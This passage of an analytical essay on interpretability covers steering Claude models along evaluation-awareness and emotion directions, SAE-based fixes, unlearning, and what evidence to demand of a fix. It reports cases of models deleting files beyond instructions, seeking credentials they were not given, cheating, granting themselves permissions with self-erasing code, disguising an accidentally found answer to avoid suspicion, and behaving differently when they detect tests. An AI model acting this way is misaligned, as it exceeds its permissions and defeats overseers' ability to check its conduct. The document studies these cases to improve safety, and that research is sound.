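A direction might also represent both awareness and something else, such as ethics. Steering against it would then weaken both, and the loss of ethics could cause the misconduct. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the feature labels nor the prompts refer to good or bad behaviour. That is only modest reassurance, since a label describes what activates a feature and may omit some of its direction's effects.

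The team also steered Sonnet 4.5 in longer conversations, in which another model set up scenarios designed to draw out misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 tended to misbehave more under the steering settings where it mentioned tests less often. Anthropic offers two explanations, which correspond to the two sides of the dispute in psychiatry. An internal variable might be a common cause that both prompts the mentions and restrains misconduct. Or writing that the scenario looks like a test might itself restrain the model, just as insomnia might cause fatigue. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by adding or deleting such sentences in the model's response while keeping the steering the same.

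One transcript from the main test is evidence for an internal variable. The unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test, yet steering against a direction for testing made it delete them. However, the steered model stopped writing out its reasoning about the deletion, so the steering may just have impaired its reasoning.

None of this establishes that the features matter when nobody is steering. To check, the team collected ten responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 to each of the 100 scenarios, and tested whether the activations of four features predicted which responses would be bad. The activations predicted this better than chance, but weakly. This gives some support to the claim that the model uses these features, though they seem to account for only a small part of the variation in its behaviour.

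### The same experiment on later models

Anthropic later repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 and extended it to tests of deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology (*System Card*, 2026). For an early version of Mythos Preview, it used three directions derived from pairs of prompts, and no SAE features. Steering against them moderately increased misconduct, mostly by making the model more willing to help people with harmful requests. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The steered model still behaved better on average than the unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic describes these results as consistent with those for earlier models.

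So evaluation awareness does not look like a common cause of good behaviour in general. A common cause can affect some behaviours more than others, but if it has almost no effect on some of them, we learn little about the other behaviours by testing one.

Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and its activations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic reported that this had affected behaviour only modestly so far.

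Counting how often a model mentions being tested is an increasingly poor way to measure its awareness of tests. In the test conversations with Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of this awareness in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns, most of which did not mention it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An edit that stops a model from mentioning tests will look successful by this measure even if the model still recognises them.

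### Steering and destructive actions

Mythos Preview sometimes took drastic steps to finish a task, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. Anthropic studied an earlier version that did this more often. It took real transcripts, cut them off just before the destructive step, and steered the model as it continued them.

Many of the directions were emotion vectors, which researchers calculate from the model's activations on stories about a particular emotion. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed", which an engineer might expect to make the model safer, made destructive actions more common. Steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less common, as did steering towards character traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". This is probably because the model reasoned less before acting when steered towards calm, and more when steered towards negative emotions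 or caution.

The same pattern appeared without steering. Positive emotion vectors were more active, and negative ones less active, just before destructive actions than before harmless ones in similar transcripts. This makes it less likely that the steering results came only from artificial states created by steering.

The team also found SAE features whose effect depended on the strength of steering. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not received. Steering against a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" made the model pursue the task by ordinary means instead. Steering towards the same feature also reduced the search, but because the model called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate steering towards such a feature made misconduct more common, while stronger steering made it less common.

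Anthropic's explanation is that these features represent both a forbidden act and its badness. A small increase makes the act more salient, and a large one triggers refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering by an amount α changes the tendency to misbehave by

α − 3 × max(0, α − 1)

The tendency rises by 1 at α = 1 but falls by 1 at α = 2, because the refusal term is then larger than α. A common cause with a fixed loading could not have this effect, since raising it would always move the behaviour in the same direction. A safety fix may therefore work at full strength but increase misconduct if something later weakens it.

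A fix might also stop working after more training. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. It found no clear relationship between a feature's steering effects and the change in its activation, which agrees with Vetter and colleagues' results. In some cases it had more success searching the training data for key phrases from the misconduct, and found examples that had reinforced very similar behaviour. A developer can correct such examples without knowing anything about features.

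### Emotions or situations?

Steering towards calm made Mythos Preview more destructive, so "calm" may be the wrong name for what the direction changes. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) presents two hypotheses about emotion vectors. They may correspond to internal states that work like emotions, so that something like desperation pushes the model towards extreme measures. Or they may represent the model's situation, including how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone, and the model then does whatever usually follows in such situations in its training text.

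People describe situations in emotional language, so emotion vectors would pick up some information about those situations even if nothing like an emotion affected the model. Steering with them could still work, because the directions for "desperate" and "few options left" may overlap. Both hypotheses are therefore consistent with the claim that the vectors control behaviour, but they differ on whether "emotion" is the right label for them.

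Peiris gives several reasons to favour an explanation in terms of situations. Paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a character trait, but steering towards either made Mythos Preview less destructive. This makes sense if both put the model into a situation that calls for care. Similarly, activation of the "desperate" vector rose when the model was stuck on a task and fell once the model found a way forward, even by cheating. In one case, it rose while the model genuinely tried to prove something unprovable and fell when the model settled on a trivial approach. Activation of the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof.

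Satisfaction with a wrong proof doesn't help decide whether the model has an emotion or a representation of the situation, because either would depend on whether the model represented the task as finished. Peiris finds the case hard to explain as an emotion because the model had achieved nothing, but people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

In an earlier study of Sonnet 4.5 that Peiris discusses, steering towards desperation increased cheating, but the model's text showed no sign of desperation. Steering against calm also increased cheating, but filled the text with capitals and interruptions. Peiris argues that if desperation were the cause, amplifying it should have produced visibly desperate text. The results are some evidence that the vector's effect on conduct can be separated from its effect on tone. But Peiris's argument also assumes that an emotion has to show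 in what a model writes, which is less clear.

The two hypotheses imply different fixes. If emotions drive misconduct, developers should steer models towards calm, watch for desperation as an early warning of cheating, and train models to have balanced emotional dispositions. If situations drive it, steering towards calm may change only the tone, and developers need to change how the model represents its situation. Peiris's most serious example is a study in which three leading models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. If models escalate because their training text is full of crises that escalate, a calm model might do the same.

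Peiris proposes deciding between the hypotheses by looking at two episodes in which earlier versions of Mythos Preview hid what they had done. In one, the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have, using code that erased itself afterwards. In the other, the model came across the answer to a task by accident in search results and used it, but widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. SAE features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in these episodes, but Anthropic did not report whether the emotion vectors were. If the emotion vectors were flat while the SAE features were strongly active, what matters for concealment would lie outside the emotion vectors.

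Researchers could also calculate how closely the concealment features align with the 171 emotion vectors. Anthropic did this for the "unsafe and risky code" feature. The three closest emotion vectors were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine similarity of 0.13. Since 0.13² is about 0.017, each vector accounts for less than 2 per cent of the feature's squared length.

If emotion vectors stayed flat in the concealment test, an alarm based on them could miss deliberate concealment. The test would not show whether emotions drive other kinds of misconduct, since they might contribute to reckless deletion even if they have nothing to do with concealment.

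Another of Peiris's tests compares timing. If SAE features for cheating become active before the desperation vector or at the same time, Peiris would count desperation as a correlate of the situation rather than a cause of the cheating. That doesn't follow, because a cause can have earlier causes. Insomnia that follows a bereavement still causes fatigue. A better test would vary desperation and the situation separately. An experimenter could steer along only the part of the desperation vector that is at right angles to the directions for the situation, then steer along those directions while holding that part fixed. Peiris accepts that identifying the model's own variables would require interventions.

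### Hiding knowledge and removing it

Unlearning methods are meant to remove a model's knowledge of a hazardous subject so that it can no longer answer questions about it. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had put through unlearning for cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Unlearning that generalised seemed to work through something like a backdoor, a mechanism that detects certain inputs and switches the model to a different response.

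Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) similarly reports that standard tests can suggest a model has forgotten something, but that the results differed when researchers changed the questions and prompted the model strategically.

A safety fix can remove a model's hazardous knowledge or only its access to that knowledge, and ordinary tests can fail to distinguish the two. Suppose a model's score on hazardous questions is knowledge × access, which starts at 2 × 1 = 2. Setting either factor to 0 brings the score to 0. If access is later restored to 1, the score returns to 2 if the model lost only access, but stays at 0 if it lost the knowledge. Ablating a feature could have either effect, and testing the model immediately afterwards would not show which.

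Anthropic has also tested GRAM, a training method that makes removal easier by directing what the model learns about each hazardous subject into a separate module. Deleting a module removed the corresponding ability about as effectively as leaving the data out of training, and did not reduce general performance. The team also found that restoring the ability with a small amount of malicious training data was about as hard as teaching it to a model trained without the hazardous data.

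When a developer has arranged for an ability to depend on a particular module, deleting that module has a predictable effect. But researchers fit an SAE after the model has learned, and nothing in that process ensures that an ability depends on one feature.

### Side effects

Early attempts at unlearning with SAE features had substantial side effects. In 2024, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, found that editing several features at once could make a model unlearn several topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing retraining method. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) reported better results from edits that fix feature values only when certain conditions are met. These edits reduced the model's ability to answer harmful questions but preserved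 its performance on harmless ones.

The improvement confirms that how an engineer edits a feature matters, but it doesn't show that the features are composites, because editing fewer tokens should do less damage whether or not they are.

Even an edit applied only when a feature is active can affect many harmless answers. Suppose a feature for hazardous chemistry is wrongly active on one in a thousand tokens of ordinary text, and that these false alarms are independent. About 39 per cent of ordinary 500-token answers would then be edited at least once (1 − 0.999^500). One false alarm may do no harm if the edit is small, but an edit strong enough to trigger refusal could spoil the whole answer.

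### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. An engineer who already knows the concept can collect examples and calculate a direction from them, and Wu and colleagues found that simple methods of this kind did better than SAEs. Engineers can't collect examples of a concept nobody has thought of, but an SAE's dictionary of features can suggest such concepts.

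Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview followed roughly this division. The team used pairs of prompts to steer against evaluation awareness, and SAE features to look for problems in training transcripts. It flagged transcripts on which a chosen feature was unusually active, then reviewed the most worrying groups. In one case, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model emptied files. The task required deleting them, but a bug had left the model without a tool to do that. Anthropic worried that training on such cases could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

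A feature can be useful here without being a cause, just as a barometer can help predict a storm without causing it. Once the reviewers have found the bug, they can repair the training task. A wrong label wastes some of their time but does not alter the model. It matters more when they treat an inactive feature as evidence of safety, because an unreliable feature will miss some problems.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind dismisses ambitious reverse engineering as useless for research on evaluation-aware behaviour. Nanda says the method that worked was to "subtract the difference in activations on a single pair of prompts". The Sonnet 4.5 results are more favourable to SAEs. In the longer conversations, one of the two directions that stood out for increasing several kinds of misconduct was the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content. That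 feature had also become more active on the tempting scenarios over training, so the SAE contributed to discovery as well as control.

### What evidence to ask of a fix

A developer should first test the whole family of behaviours that the fix is supposed to stop, including some that played no part in choosing the feature. For example, steering with the toxic persona feature produced crime and power-seeking but no factual errors, so suppressing it may not make a model more accurate. The developer should repeat the tests at several strengths, because some features in Mythos Preview had effects that reversed as the strength changed. The developer can also lower the feature's value in different ways, such as steering, changing the prompt and retraining. If misconduct falls by different amounts even though each method lowers the feature to the same value, the feature may be an ambiguous composite.

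Tests for side effects should record what the model does instead of the misconduct, as well as whether the misconduct stops. In the credentials case, measuring only misconduct would not show whether the model had switched to ordinary means or refused to continue. The developer should also compare the fix with an equally effective prompt or simple steering direction, since there is little reason to accept extra damage just because the edit uses an SAE.

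New situations matter because tests can cover only a small part of what users will ask. If a model misbehaves in 3 per cent of cases, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 independent tests is 0.97^100, or nearly 5 per cent. Finding no failures in 100 tests therefore can't rule out a rate of almost 3 per cent, or nearly 30,000 bad answers in a million conversations. The new tests should also differ in kind from the old ones, because a hundred variations on one scenario provide much less information than a hundred different scenarios.

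Developers should then train the edited model further, both on harmless data and on a little of the data that could restore the behaviour. The best comparison is with a model that never had the behaviour. If the edited model recovers the behaviour much faster than that model learns it, the fix probably left most of the mechanism in place. Developers should also retest the edit after each round of training, because training may have changed the features' effects.

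Finally, a fix that acts on features leaves the reconstruction error in place, and that error may still cause misbehaviour. To test this, an experimenter can copy only the error from a prompt on which the unedited model misbehaves into the edited model's run on a similar, harmless prompt. If the edited model then misbehaves, but does not when given an error of similar size from another harmless prompt, the fix has failed to remove a cause of the misbehaviour. A negative result is less informative, because the error may cause misbehaviour only in combination with certain features.

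### When a working fix is enough

Many interpretability researchers now put practical results ahead of complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team announced such a change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic in December 2026. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether features are real, because a fix can work either way. The history of aspirin offers some support, since doctors had prescribed it for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain.

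The pragmatic reply is enough if a developer can measure the behaviour directly, in conditions like those of actual use, and can withdraw the fix if it fails. Suppose a company steers a customer service model to stop it from recommending a rival's products. The company can count the recommendations each day, and a few failures would do little harm, so it needs evidence only for the control claim.

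The same reply is much weaker when failures are rare and catastrophic, or when the model may behave differently in tests. If a model can detect tests, it may behave well after a fix because it is being tested, not because the fix worked. More tests of the same kind won't help. The developer needs some reason to accept the use claim, that the edited variable also produces the behaviour outside tests. Without one, it is safer to rely on measures that don't depend on the feature, such as limiting what the model can access.

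Steering can still be a useful test in such cases, though an increase in misconduct is easier to interpret than no increase. If steering against evaluation awareness increases misconduct and steering with random features doesn't, the developer has reason to investigate, even if the steering direction only roughly summarises what the model detects. If misconduct doesn't increase, the model may be well behaved, or the direction may have missed the variable that affects its behaviour.
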